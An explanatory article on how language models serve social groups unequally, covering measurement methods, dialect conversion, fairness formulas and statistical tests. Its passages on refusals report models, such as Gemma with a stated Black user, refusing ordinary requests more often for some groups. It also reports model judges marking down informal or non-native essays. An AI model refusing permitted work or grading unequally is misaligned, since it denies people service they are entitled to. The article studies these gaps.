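# Unequal performance of text generators across social groups: lower quality, less diversity and less richness

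## What unequal performance between groups means

Disparate performance is systematically lower quality, diversity or richness in a system's output for one social group than for another. The term comes from research on fairness in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that builds software for handling human language. Much of that research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can perform unequally without producing slurs or stereotypes if it does the same job less well for some people. Researchers call the resulting damage a quality-of-service harm, which Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe as an unjust distribution of benefits that arises when a technology works better for some groups than for others.

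In an invented example, two tenants live in a city where the law gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit. One types into a chatbot, "I moved here from Vermont last year. Write a letter asking my landlord for my deposit back." The other types the same words but with "Nigeria" in place of "Vermont". Where they used to live has no bearing on the deposit. These are matched prompts, requests that have the same meaning and differ only in a cue. A cue is anything in the input from which a model could infer a group.

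The first tenant gets a letter that gives the 21-day deadline, asks for an itemised list of deductions and mentions the small-claims court. The second gets a courteous letter with a 60-day deadline and little else. The wrong deadline lowers the second letter's quality, which is how well an output does the task the user asked for, such as being correct, complete and usable. Not asking for the list or mentioning the court lowers its richness, which is how much specific, correct and relevant content a single output holds.

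Diversity is how much outputs differ from one another when someone repeats the same kind of request, so a shortfall would appear only if both tenants kept asking. Suppose each requests nine more versions. The first tenant then has ten letters that take different approaches, some friendly, some legalistic, and one offering to meet in person, while the second has ten near copies of the same paragraph.

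Lower quality, less diversity and less richness can occur separately. A letter can be accurate but lack detail, or be detailed but give the wrong deadline, and ten identical letters might all be excellent. None of the letters insults anyone. The second tenant never sees the first tenant's letters, so she can't know that hers are worse.

### Sampling, and the tools for scoring it

One pair of letters would not prove that the model serves the two tenants differently, because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Early draws affect later ones (a letter that opens with "Dear Sir" will probably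 stay formal), so a tenant who sends the same prompt twice will usually get two different letters.

The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1 they keep those values. At 0.5 they move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. Near zero, the most likely token is chosen practically every time, and repeated answers become almost identical.

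In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to measure and reduce bias, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) warn that temperature and similar settings can change measured bias so drastically that the same test on the same data gives contradictory results. A performance gap, the size of the difference between groups on a stated measure, therefore depends on the whole distribution of possible answers for each group. Finding it takes many samples per prompt and a record of the settings.

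Someone then has to score the samples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Gallegos and colleagues complain that people treat the items and the rule as one thing, when the same items could be scored in several ways. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A program computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which lets one calculate how similar two texts are.

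A language model judge is a language model that a researcher uses to score the outputs of other models, for instance by rating each tenant's letter from 1 to 10 for usefulness. Judges are cheap and can score open-ended text, but they may be biased. The survey documents biases in older automatic scorers. Toxicity classifiers flag African American English disproportionately often, and sentiment classifiers can misread statements about people with disabilities as negative. A judge with the same fault could create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

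### Groups and harms

Gallegos and colleagues define a social group as people who share an identity trait, which can be fixed, dependent on context or produced by society. Their examples are the categories that anti-discrimination law protects, such as age, disability, race, religion and sex. They concede that the boundaries between groups are contestable and that labelling people can make those boundaries seem more legitimate than they may be. But measuring a gap between groups requires labels. Broad labels can also hide gaps. A system can score equally well for men and women, and equally well for Black and white users, and still serve Black women worse than everyone else.

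Blodgett's doctoral thesis, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (2021), distinguishes two kinds of harm that come up throughout this literature. A representational harm arises when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.

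The second tenant's letter does not clearly fit either category, and researchers disagree about where unequal performance belongs. It can lead to allocational harm if she waits 60 days and never gets her money. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection on a larger scale, noting that as language models spread through workplaces, unequal usefulness can lead to unequal wages.

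### A definition with three undefined nouns

In their survey's table of social biases, Gallegos and colleagues define "disparate system performance" as "degraded understanding, diversity, or richness in language processing or generation" that affects one social group or language variety more than another. This definition is broader than most because it covers more than mistakes. A system could get every fact right for everyone and still produce less diverse or less rich text for some people.

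The definition leaves all three nouns undefined. Richness could mean a large vocabulary, many facts, or just length. Diversity could mean variation among ten answers to one prompt, the range of words within a single answer, or the range of characters in a batch of stories. A model might do well by one of these meanings and badly by another. Understanding is even harder to assess, because researchers can't observe it directly. They can check whether the output served its purpose, so quality is the more workable term.

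The table's one example doesn't clarify diversity or richness either. It is the phrase "he woke af", which software misclassifies as not English more often than it does equivalent phrases in Standard American English. In its discussion of test datasets, the survey again illustrates disparate performance with a task that has a correct answer, working out whom a "he" or "she" refers to. WinoBias, one such dataset, has 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations, and a fair model should be equally accurate whether or not the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job.

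### From labelled tweets to open-ended text

The "he woke af" example comes from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017), which tested language identification, the step at which software decides what language a message is in. One popular tool, langid.py, classified the full tweet containing the phrase as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. An analyst studying American opinion on Twitter might well discard everything the software does not label as English, and so exclude the people who wrote those messages.

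Blodgett and O'Connor used a public collection of 59.2 million tweets from 2013. The tweets had locations but no information about race, so an earlier project had matched the locations to census figures and fitted a statistical model of which words went with which neighbourhoods. They kept tweets in which the model attributed more than 80% of the words to African American language, and selected white-aligned tweets the same way. These labels describe the language and only loosely the person writing it, because not all African Americans speak African American English and some of its speakers are not African American.

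The language of longer tweets is easier to identify, and the two groups' tweets differ in length, which could have distorted the comparison. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore sorted the tweets into four length bands and sampled 2,500 per group from each, 20,000 in all. Nearly every tweet they inspected by hand was in English, so they measured accuracy as the percentage of tweets that a tool labelled as English. The percentages for the shortest and longest bands were as follows.

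| Tool | African American-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | African American-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter's own | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

On short messages, the gap for Twitter's tool was 19.7 percentage points. On long messages the gaps were small, and the one for Twitter's tool was reversed. But short messages matter, because 41.7% of the African American-aligned tweets had five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculated that an analyst relying on Twitter's labels would find African American speakers' opinions in short messages 27% less common, relative to white speakers' opinions, than they really were.

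The software is old and the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but later work adopted the same form of measurement. Performance meant classification accuracy, every item had one right answer, and the gap was the difference in accuracy between groups. Two researchers with quite different views about fairness would therefore have calculated the same gap of 19.7.

Only parts of the tenants' letters have an answer key. A researcher can mark factual claims, such as whether the deadline is 21 days, much as one marks a tweet's language. But there are thousands of acceptable letters, and no list of them exists to check against. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to generators, defining disparate performance as performing differently for different subpopulations, with unequal outcomes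 for those groups. Several of the measures they list, such as accuracy, precision and recall for each subgroup, are familiar from classification. They also caution that any such evaluation is limited by the evaluator's idea of performance, and that evaluators should ask whether that idea captures what the affected people need, a question that hardly came up with the tweets.

Without an answer key, an evaluator can still compare a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the social group they mention. The strictest version of this test, which Gallegos and colleagues call social group substitution, requires the two answers to be identical. They think this may be too strict. Sampling supports their view, because at an ordinary temperature a model would often fail the test even when given exactly the same prompt twice.

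Loosening the test means deciding which differences count. In an illustration from the survey, a model gets a question about a data engineer who is starting out. The answer is about identifying useful data sources when the engineer is a man and developing technical skills when the engineer is a woman. A judge who saw only one answer might give it full marks, but comparing the two reveals an assumption that the man already has the skills and the woman does not.

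Performance can also be measured in more ways when a task has no single right answer, and the measures don't always agree. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models justify decisions about people from different groups, uses eight measures, including length, elaboration and variety of vocabulary. One model, Qwen3 32B, had the largest disparities on five of them, but some other model did worse on each of the other three. Qwen's average gap in length was 74.0 words, nearly six times the 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while its gap in depth of elaboration was only 2.9 times as large as LLaMA's. A gap in length alone also doesn't show which group got the better explanation, since the extra words could be reasons or padding.

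Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so it can't be judged from a single one. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing one generated text with one human text, which cannot reveal sameness across many outputs. How much variation is desirable depends on the task. Ten letters generated for a tenant should all give the same deadline, even if they differ in other ways. When the aim is to represent people fairly, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats sameness as the failure, and cites research that found generated text about minority identities to be more uniform.

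The term "performance disparities" has broadened. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) applies it to studies of factual accuracy and reasoning, but also to studies of the values a model expresses and its willingness to answer dangerous questions. Two papers can therefore both report a performance gap while measuring entirely different things. Talat and Blodgett attribute part of the difficulty to the range of things people now do with these systems, and ask what fairness would mean for software that tutors students and for software that writes stories or plans trips.

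## How a group enters: as writer, as user and as subject

The two tenants with the deposit problem asked for the same letter in the same English. They differed only in what they had mentioned about their past, so the group entered through a fact about the user. It could also have entered through the language of the request, if one of them had written in Yoruba, or through the topic, if one of them had asked about tenancy law in Nigeria. A system can perform badly in one of these cases and well in the others.

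Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, distinguish two ways a model can perform worse for a group. It can perform worse on language used "by" the group, such as Swahili compared with French, or on content "about" the group, such as Kurdish history compared with American history. They often trace both problems to training data that contains little text by or about the group.

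The second tenant fits neither description, since she wrote standard English about an American deposit. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is an OpenAI study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers. Her case falls under what it calls first-person fairness, which is fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research on algorithms dealt with third-person fairness, or fairness to the people a system ranks or assesses, such as job applicants. But people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

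One conversation can affect both the user and the subject. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user called Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. If the letter is thin, Lakisha has received poor service and Emily may not get the job.

### One student, three comparisons

In an invented example, a student in Addis Ababa speaks Amharic at home and also writes good English. A researcher collects 100 exam questions on French history and 100 on Ethiopian history, asks a chatbot all of them in both languages, and marks the answers. The percentages of correct answers might be as follows.

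| | French history | Ethiopian history |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 90 | 75 |
| Questions in Amharic | 60 | 55 |

Comparing scores within a column isolates the effect of the student's position as a writer, because the questions keep their meaning and only the language changes. Scores are lower in Amharic than in English, by 30 points on French history and 20 on Ethiopian history. Comparing scores within a row shows the effect of the subject. Scores are lower on Ethiopian history than on French history, by 15 points in English and 5 in Amharic.

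Neither comparison tests the effect of giving the system information about the user. To test that, the researcher keeps the French questions in English and changes one line in the chatbot's stored profile, from "The user lives in Lyon" to "The user lives in Addis Ababa". If the score is 90 with the first profile and 87 with the second, the change in profile accounts for the 3-point difference.

Subjects are harder to compare than languages or profiles. A question about Ethiopia's Battle of Adwa and one about France's Battle of Sedan can't be matched prompts, and the French questions may be easier. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the same types of question about both countries (dates, commanders, treaties) and having historians rate their difficulty, but some doubt will remain.

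When a researcher changes both topic and language, the share of the gap due to each can depend on which is changed first. The gap between French history in English and Ethiopian history in Amharic is 35 points. If the researcher changes the topic first, 15 points are due to topic and 20 to language. If they change the language first, 5 are due to topic and 30 to language. Both calculations are correct, because switching from English to Amharic lowers the score by 20 points for Ethiopian history and by 30 for French history.

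Writing in Amharic also suggests that the student is Ethiopian, since most people who write it are. The model may handle the language badly, or it may answer differently when a prompt suggests that the user is Ethiopian. An English prompt that mentions the student's first language would test only the second explanation.

The student may give up on Amharic and type in English. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such switching hides poor service, because the company sees users getting decent answers and nobody complaining. They recommend asking people how they adjust their prompts to get useful answers, rather than whether they can get them.

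### Names, biographies and past conversations

Researchers rarely have a panel of such students, so they usually simulate group membership. The easiest way is to change a first name. Social scientists did this long before chatbots. In a 2004 experiment with fictitious job applications, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that names such as Emily and Greg brought 50% more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

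Changing only the name in a prompt allows a clean comparison, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect bias that arises from how people write or what they ask about. They also acknowledge that models associate names with gender, race, religion and age to varying extents. Their results apply to chatbots that have access to the user's name, as ChatGPT did in about 15% of chats when they wrote.

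A stated biography, such as "I am a Black woman", is a much clearer signal, but few people begin a question that way. It is more realistic for testing chatbots that store facts about their users. A third option is to put a real person's earlier conversation before the test question. This is closer to ordinary use, but the conversation also adds its own topics and style to the prompt.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether these methods are interchangeable. They ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, including GPT-5.2, with cues for Black and white, male and female Americans. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, in cases where neither race nor gender should affect the answer. Every answer had to be a yes, a no or a dollar figure.

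For each prompt, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the model's answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

The choice of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the choice of race did. Results for different cues for the same race correlated at about 0.66, while results for the same cue for different races correlated at about 0.98. Dialect agreed least with the other cues (about 0.49), names and stated identities agreed fairly well (0.84), and three different lists of names gave almost the same results (about 0.99).

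A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because constant differences don't affect it. If a model recommended $2,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1. So Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. They found little or no difference between Black and white users when names or past conversations signalled race, but often found one when dialect or stated identity did. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some cues and white users with others. Two research teams could therefore test the same model on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions because one used names and the other used dialect.

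### Converting text into a dialect

Dialect is harder to simulate than a name, because it requires rewording the whole prompt without changing its meaning. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) introduces a rule-based program that does this for 50 dialects of English. The program draws on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English and covers 189 of the 235 grammatical features that linguists have catalogued there.

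The program first labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence, then searches for places where a feature of the chosen dialect could occur. One rule turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English", and another turns "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". The program always applies features that are obligatory in the dialect, and it applies moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30%. Since the rules should preserve meaning, a researcher can convert an existing benchmark into the dialect and keep its answer key.

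Seventy-two people checked about 19,000 converted sentences in their own dialects. Of the 92 rules they assessed, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower for whole questions. The checkers accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English, a variety spoken by Mexican Americans, and only 66.1% in Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of features in Indian English. For example, if each change has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a question with eight changes has only a 66% chance of being entirely right.

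These errors can inflate a measured gap. On a reading test, the language model BERT scored 77.2 out of 100 with standard English questions and 70.8 with the program's Indian English versions. After Indian speakers corrected those versions, it scored 72.3. The gap was 6.4 points with the program's text and 4.9 with the corrected text, so the program's text overstated it by about 30%.

The measured gap can also be too small when the program changes very little. The program altered 85.4% of the questions for Indian English but only 21.6% for Chicano English, so a small gap for Chicano English is partly due to most of the questions still being in standard English. It also doesn't change vocabulary, and its rules come from linguists' interviews with speakers, who may write differently from how they talk.

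Other converters have similar problems. *DialectLLM* (2026), a system that generates conversations in dialect, had native speakers of six dialects compare its output with that of an earlier converter, Trans-EnV. They preferred the newer system about 99% of the time and complained of awkward or incorrect grammar in the older one. Their preference doesn't show that the newer system's output matches how people write. *DialectGen* (2025), a benchmark for systems that generate images and video, used a much simpler method, replacing single words with dialect equivalents, but checks by dialect speakers still removed 35.9% of the prompts.

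Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, consider prompts from real speakers the best evidence. Where recruiting speakers is too expensive, they recommend converting prompts into dialect with a rule-based tool rather than a language model, because language models tend to exaggerate dialect features. They treat poor answers to converted prompts as evidence of bias against text in African American English, but say that evidence of bias against Black Americans would require prompts written by real people.

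### A flawed set of paired tweets

Comparisons that use text by real speakers can also mislead if the texts differ in more than dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by paid online workers. The tweets come from the same research on tweets and neighbourhoods that Blodgett and O'Connor drew on.

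The workers' instructions described standard English as the language of formal settings. Workers had to write out acronyms, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons, changes unrelated to dialect. They were supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but they often dropped them. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original than in its standard version over 10% of the time. Some workers also expanded contractions without being asked, which made the standard versions longer and stiffer.

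Profanity matters because toxic prompts are more likely to produce toxic replies. Hofmann and colleagues used these pairs to test what models associate with a tweet's writer, and found that models linked writers of the African American English versions to more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. Harvey and colleagues did not rerun the test with cleaner pairs, so their critique doesn't prove this finding wrong. But some of the measured prejudice could be a reaction to swearing or informality, and it is impossible to tell how much from the dataset.

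They suggest comparing the original tweets with tweets that are not in African American English, which are likely to be about as informal. But the two sets would then no longer say the same things. A researcher has to choose between matching meaning and matching tone, unless someone writes new pairs that match in both.

### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state an identity with users who write in a dialect. The study took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". It asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond to each in one sentence.

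Each Wikipedia opening appeared under six conditions. In three, a biography presented the user as a male sales executive who described himself as white, Black or Singaporean. The other three had no biography, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The Wikipedia text stayed in standard English. The biographies therefore tested the effect of the user's group and the dialects tested the effect of the writer's group, while the subject stayed the same.

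The main measure was BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference text, here the original Wikipedia sentence. A program gives every token an embedding. For each token in the answer, it finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Doing the same from the reference to the answer gives the recall, R. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and a typical answer in this experiment scored about 0.89.

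The table shows differences in BERTScore, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for some openings being harder than others. The refusal rates are for Gemma only, because Qwen never refused.

| Condition | Difference in BERTScore | Gemma refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated white | baseline for stated identities | 20.7% |
| Stated Black | −0.0084 | 28.9% |
| Stated Singaporean | −0.0097 | 18.8% |
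| Standard English, no biography | baseline for dialects | 4.5% |
| African American English | −0.0033 | 5.4% |
| Singlish | +0.0066 | 0.8% |

Answers were less similar to the reference when the user stated a Black identity. The gap was less than half as large when the user wrote in African American English. For Singaporeans the gap reversed, and Singlish scored higher than standard English. All four differences were statistically significant, but with 24,669 scored answers, even very small differences would be significant. The largest was about 1% of a typical score, roughly half of Qwen's lead over Gemma (about 0.02).

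The two baselines also differ. The standard English condition has no biography, and adding the white sales executive's biography lowered the score by about 0.01, roughly as much as changing "White" to "Black" did. Part of dialect's apparent advantage therefore comes from leaving out the biography. Haq and Saldías write in their abstract that dialect prompts came closer to the reference than standard English prompts, but for African American English this is true only in comparison with prompts that included a biography.

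The same problem affects their explanation of the refusals. They argue that identity keywords trigger safety training but dialect doesn't, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". But refusals were also rare for standard English prompts without a biography. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. Most of the others were requests for the full prompt or for clarification, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. Still, the stated Black user received more refusals than the stated white user for the same openings, so service was unequal even if safety filters didn't cause the gap.

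Haq and Saldías left refusals out of the similarity scores, which removed far more answers for the user stated to be Black than for the others. If the openings that led to refusals were the difficult ones, his average looks better than it should.

They also measured how negatively each answer portrayed its subject relative to Wikipedia, using a scale based on probabilities from 0 to 1. Answers to users stated to be Black or Singaporean were less negative than answers to users stated to be white, by 0.005 and 0.008 respectively. Answers to prompts in African American English and Singlish were more negative than answers to prompts in standard English, by 0.006 and 0.016 respectively. These differences are also small, and a less negative answer isn't necessarily better, for example when its subject is a corrupt politician.

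BERTScore measures how closely a text resembles a particular sentence, which is only loosely related to whether the text is correct. In one condition, Gemma completed a sentence about anarchism in Algeria for the user stated to be Black, then added "Good luck with your sales work," which would lower the score without making the answer less accurate. Errors can also lower the score very little. Qwen wrote that former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. served in the House from 2003 to 2011 instead of 1995 to 2012, but different years have similar embeddings.

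The dialect prompts are also rough imitations. Haq and Saldías drafted them with help from a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions, but did not involve native speakers. As printed, the African American English instruction includes "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like a mistake rather than a feature of the dialect. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in these two models, stating an identity and imitating a dialect had different effects, and that the effects on similarity were tiny.

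### Overlapping groups

Every user described in that experiment was a man with the same job. This keeps the comparison simple, but it can't reveal a gap that affects only Black women, or only older Black women with little schooling, because that requires testing those combinations of traits.

The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. In their audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, Harvey and colleagues used 720 prompts, 30 for each of the 24 combinations of six varieties of English and four levels of formality. Dividing the same prompts further by two genders and four age bands would have left fewer than four per combination.

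If a system's true accuracy for a group is 80%, a test with 30 independent prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Reliably telling 80% from 75% takes roughly 1,100 prompts per group. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination that precisely would take more than a million prompts. If a group can also be defined by only some of the traits, such as all women over 60 regardless of race, there are over 59,000 groups.

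It is hard to make prompts represent the right people, even though a computer can generate them in bulk, as Tonneau and colleagues did with many millions. First names reveal little about schooling or disability, and no converter produces the English of an elderly, partly deaf immigrant from Lagos. Most researchers could not recruit real speakers for 1,024 combinations, and some combinations may have few members to recruit.

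Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 51 of 1,024 groups would appear to get worse or better service than average even if the system treated everyone alike. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but detecting real differences would then take even more prompts per group.

So auditors have to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably according to who uses the system and how a bad answer could harm them. They can take some traits from anti-discrimination law, but it omits others that matter here. Weidinger and colleagues point out that social class and education shape how people write, yet the law in most countries doesn't protect either.

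## How a quality gap is defined and calculated

To measure the difference between the two tenants' letters, a researcher first has to decide what makes a letter good. Correctness and completeness are the easiest to check. The tone should be firm enough for the landlord to take the letter seriously and polite enough not to start a conflict. Usefulness is the hardest to judge from the text, because it depends on whether the tenant gets her money back.

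How much each measure matters depends on the task. A higher refusal rate for one group is a shortfall if a shop's chatbot is refusing to explain how to return a faulty kettle. It may be a benefit if a tutoring chatbot is refusing to write pupils' essays and asking them for outlines instead, which may be what the school wants.

The way a researcher counts refusals can change which group seems worse off. Suppose two groups each ask the shop's chatbot 200 questions. For the first group, the chatbot gets 180 right and 10 wrong, and refuses 10. For the second, it gets 168 right and 8 wrong, and refuses 24. If refusals count as failures, the scores are 90% and 84%. If the researcher leaves refusals out, as Haq and Saldías did, the scores are 94.7% and 95.5%, and the second group seems to get slightly better service.

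### The fairness condition

Gallegos and colleagues define group fairness with a formula:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

M is the measure, such as the percentage of correct answers. G and G′ are two social groups, and M(G) and M(G′) are their scores. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, not which group is ahead. ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the evaluator will accept. The condition must hold for every pair of groups, so the best-served group can be at most ε ahead of the worst-served one.

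The evaluator has to choose M and ε, the two main decisions in applying the formula. Gallegos and colleagues call the choice of M subjective and dependent on context, and they give no value for ε. If refusals count as failures, the shop's chatbot passes with an ε of 10 percentage points but not with an ε of 5.

M also has to mean the same thing for both groups. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a benchmark with two tasks that covers 30 languages. For the first task, linguists wrote 100 sentences in each language, half of them with grammatical errors of a kind that English doesn't have, and models had to identify the incorrect sentences. Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across languages because the sentences and their difficulty differ. The difference between the Finnish and Nepali scores, for example, is not a performance gap. The second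 task is to translate the same 100 English sentences into each language, so its scores can be compared.

### Differences, ratios and the worst-served group

The formula uses the absolute difference, but evaluators also use the ratio of the lower score to the higher one, and worst-group performance, the score of the group that a system serves least well. These three measures can rank the same two systems differently.

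| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First group's score | 90 | 60 |
| Second group's score | 70 | 60 |
| Difference | 20 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Worst-group performance | 70 | 60 |

System B meets the fairness condition for any ε, yet both groups would be better off with System A. Replacing A with B would be levelling down, closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. Neither the difference nor the ratio can show this. Worst-group performance can, but it doesn't reflect results for any other group. If System A's score rose to 99 for the first group and stayed at 70 for the second, its worst-group score would still be 70, although the gap would have grown to 29 points.

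Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. A system that answers 99% of questions correctly for one group and 98% for another has a success ratio of about 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair, but its failure rate is twice as high for the second group (2% against 1%). If the scores are 60% and 59%, the difference is still one point, but the failure rates are nearly the same, at 40% and 41%. When failures are rare but dangerous, as with advice on drug doses, the ratio of failures is probably more informative. A parity index, which condenses many groups' scores into one number, depends on the same choices. Publishing each group's score lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

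### Whether a gap could be due to chance

Suppose a researcher writes 200 matched prompts, each in a form that mentions Vermont and a form that mentions Nigeria. The chatbot answers 180 correctly in the first form and 168 in the second, so the gap is 6 points. If she treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from sampling) is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.0335,

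or 3.35 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.6 to 12.6 points. The interval includes zero, so she can't rule out that the chatbot treats the two forms alike.

But the answers aren't independent, because each prompt appears in both forms. She can therefore sort the prompts by what happened to each pair.

| | Correct with "Nigeria" | Wrong with "Nigeria" |
|---|---|---|
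| Correct with "Vermont" | 162 | 18 |
| Wrong with "Vermont" | 6 | 14 |

For 176 prompts, the result was the same in both forms. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 24, which split 18 to 6. If the form made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either side, and the expected split would be about 12 to 12. The test statistic is (18 − 6)²/(18 + 6) = 6, which gives a p-value of about 0.014, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 if the form made no difference. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher p-value of 0.023. The 95% interval for the gap also narrows, to about 1.3 to 10.7 points.

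The two methods differ because some prompts are easy with either place name and others are hard with either. The first method treats this variation as uncertainty about the gap, while the paired test removes it. The paired result depends on how many prompts succeeded with only one of the two names, which the totals of 180 and 168 don't show. If 32 prompts had succeeded only with "Vermont" and 20 only with "Nigeria", the totals would have been the same but the p-value would have been about 0.10. Readers therefore can't check a paired result when a study publishes only totals.

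When a model answers each prompt only once, the result also depends partly on chance. If the model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in either form, the two results will differ 18% of the time. A researcher can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and using the proportion of correct answers. But ten answers to each of 200 prompts still provide evidence about only 200 prompts, and treating them as answers to 2,000 separate prompts would make the confidence interval too narrow.

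Researchers combine repeated answers in different ways. Burkert and colleagues ran their grammar test three times at each model's default temperature and reported both the average and the worst run. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had models rate each tweet five times and took the majority vote. Voting makes results steadier but can shrink a gap in reliability. If a model is right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, the majority of five answers will be right about 99% and 94% of the time, which halves the gap.

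Testing many systems creates a risk of false alarms, just as testing many groups does. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give the kind that people prefer. The researchers used rule-based programs to convert 1,843 prompts, along with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, into African American English. A reward model was right if it gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average.

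With 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 58%. Mire and colleagues used McNemar's test with the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/17, or about 0.003, the next below 0.05/16, and so on until one fails. Twelve of the 17 drops in accuracy remained significant. The p-value of 0.014 from the tenants' example would not have been significant, even as the smallest of 17.

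Picking out the largest gap among many groups causes a similar problem. If a system were truly 80% accurate for each of ten groups and a researcher tested each group with 200 separate prompts, the best and worst scores would, by chance alone, differ by about 9 points on average.

### Scoring by people

These calculations assume somebody has marked the answers correctly. For open-ended text, the usual standard is a panel of people who know the language well, but they often disagree. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), people rated generated dialogues in Estonian for coherence and fluency. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency.

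People can also be prejudiced. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that native speakers rated non-native writing lower even though they weren't told who wrote it. A lower rating for fluency may be fair, but they also rated the writers as less competent and less warm. The six language models in the study showed the same pattern in a partly weaker form. So replacing a language model judge with native speakers will not always remove bias, and neither will hiding the writer's identity when the writing itself triggers the bias.

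### Whether language model judges mark down dialect and non-native writing

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing, and asked two open models to grade every version out of 10. They told the models to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

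In essays, Llama 3.3 70B took off an average of 1.90 points for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, while Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20 and 0.90. Penalties in maths and programming were mostly close to zero. Unlike maths problems, essays have no single right answer that a grader can recognise whatever the style. The study is small, and its human scores were for each question rather than each rewritten answer, so some of the informal essays may also have been less precise.

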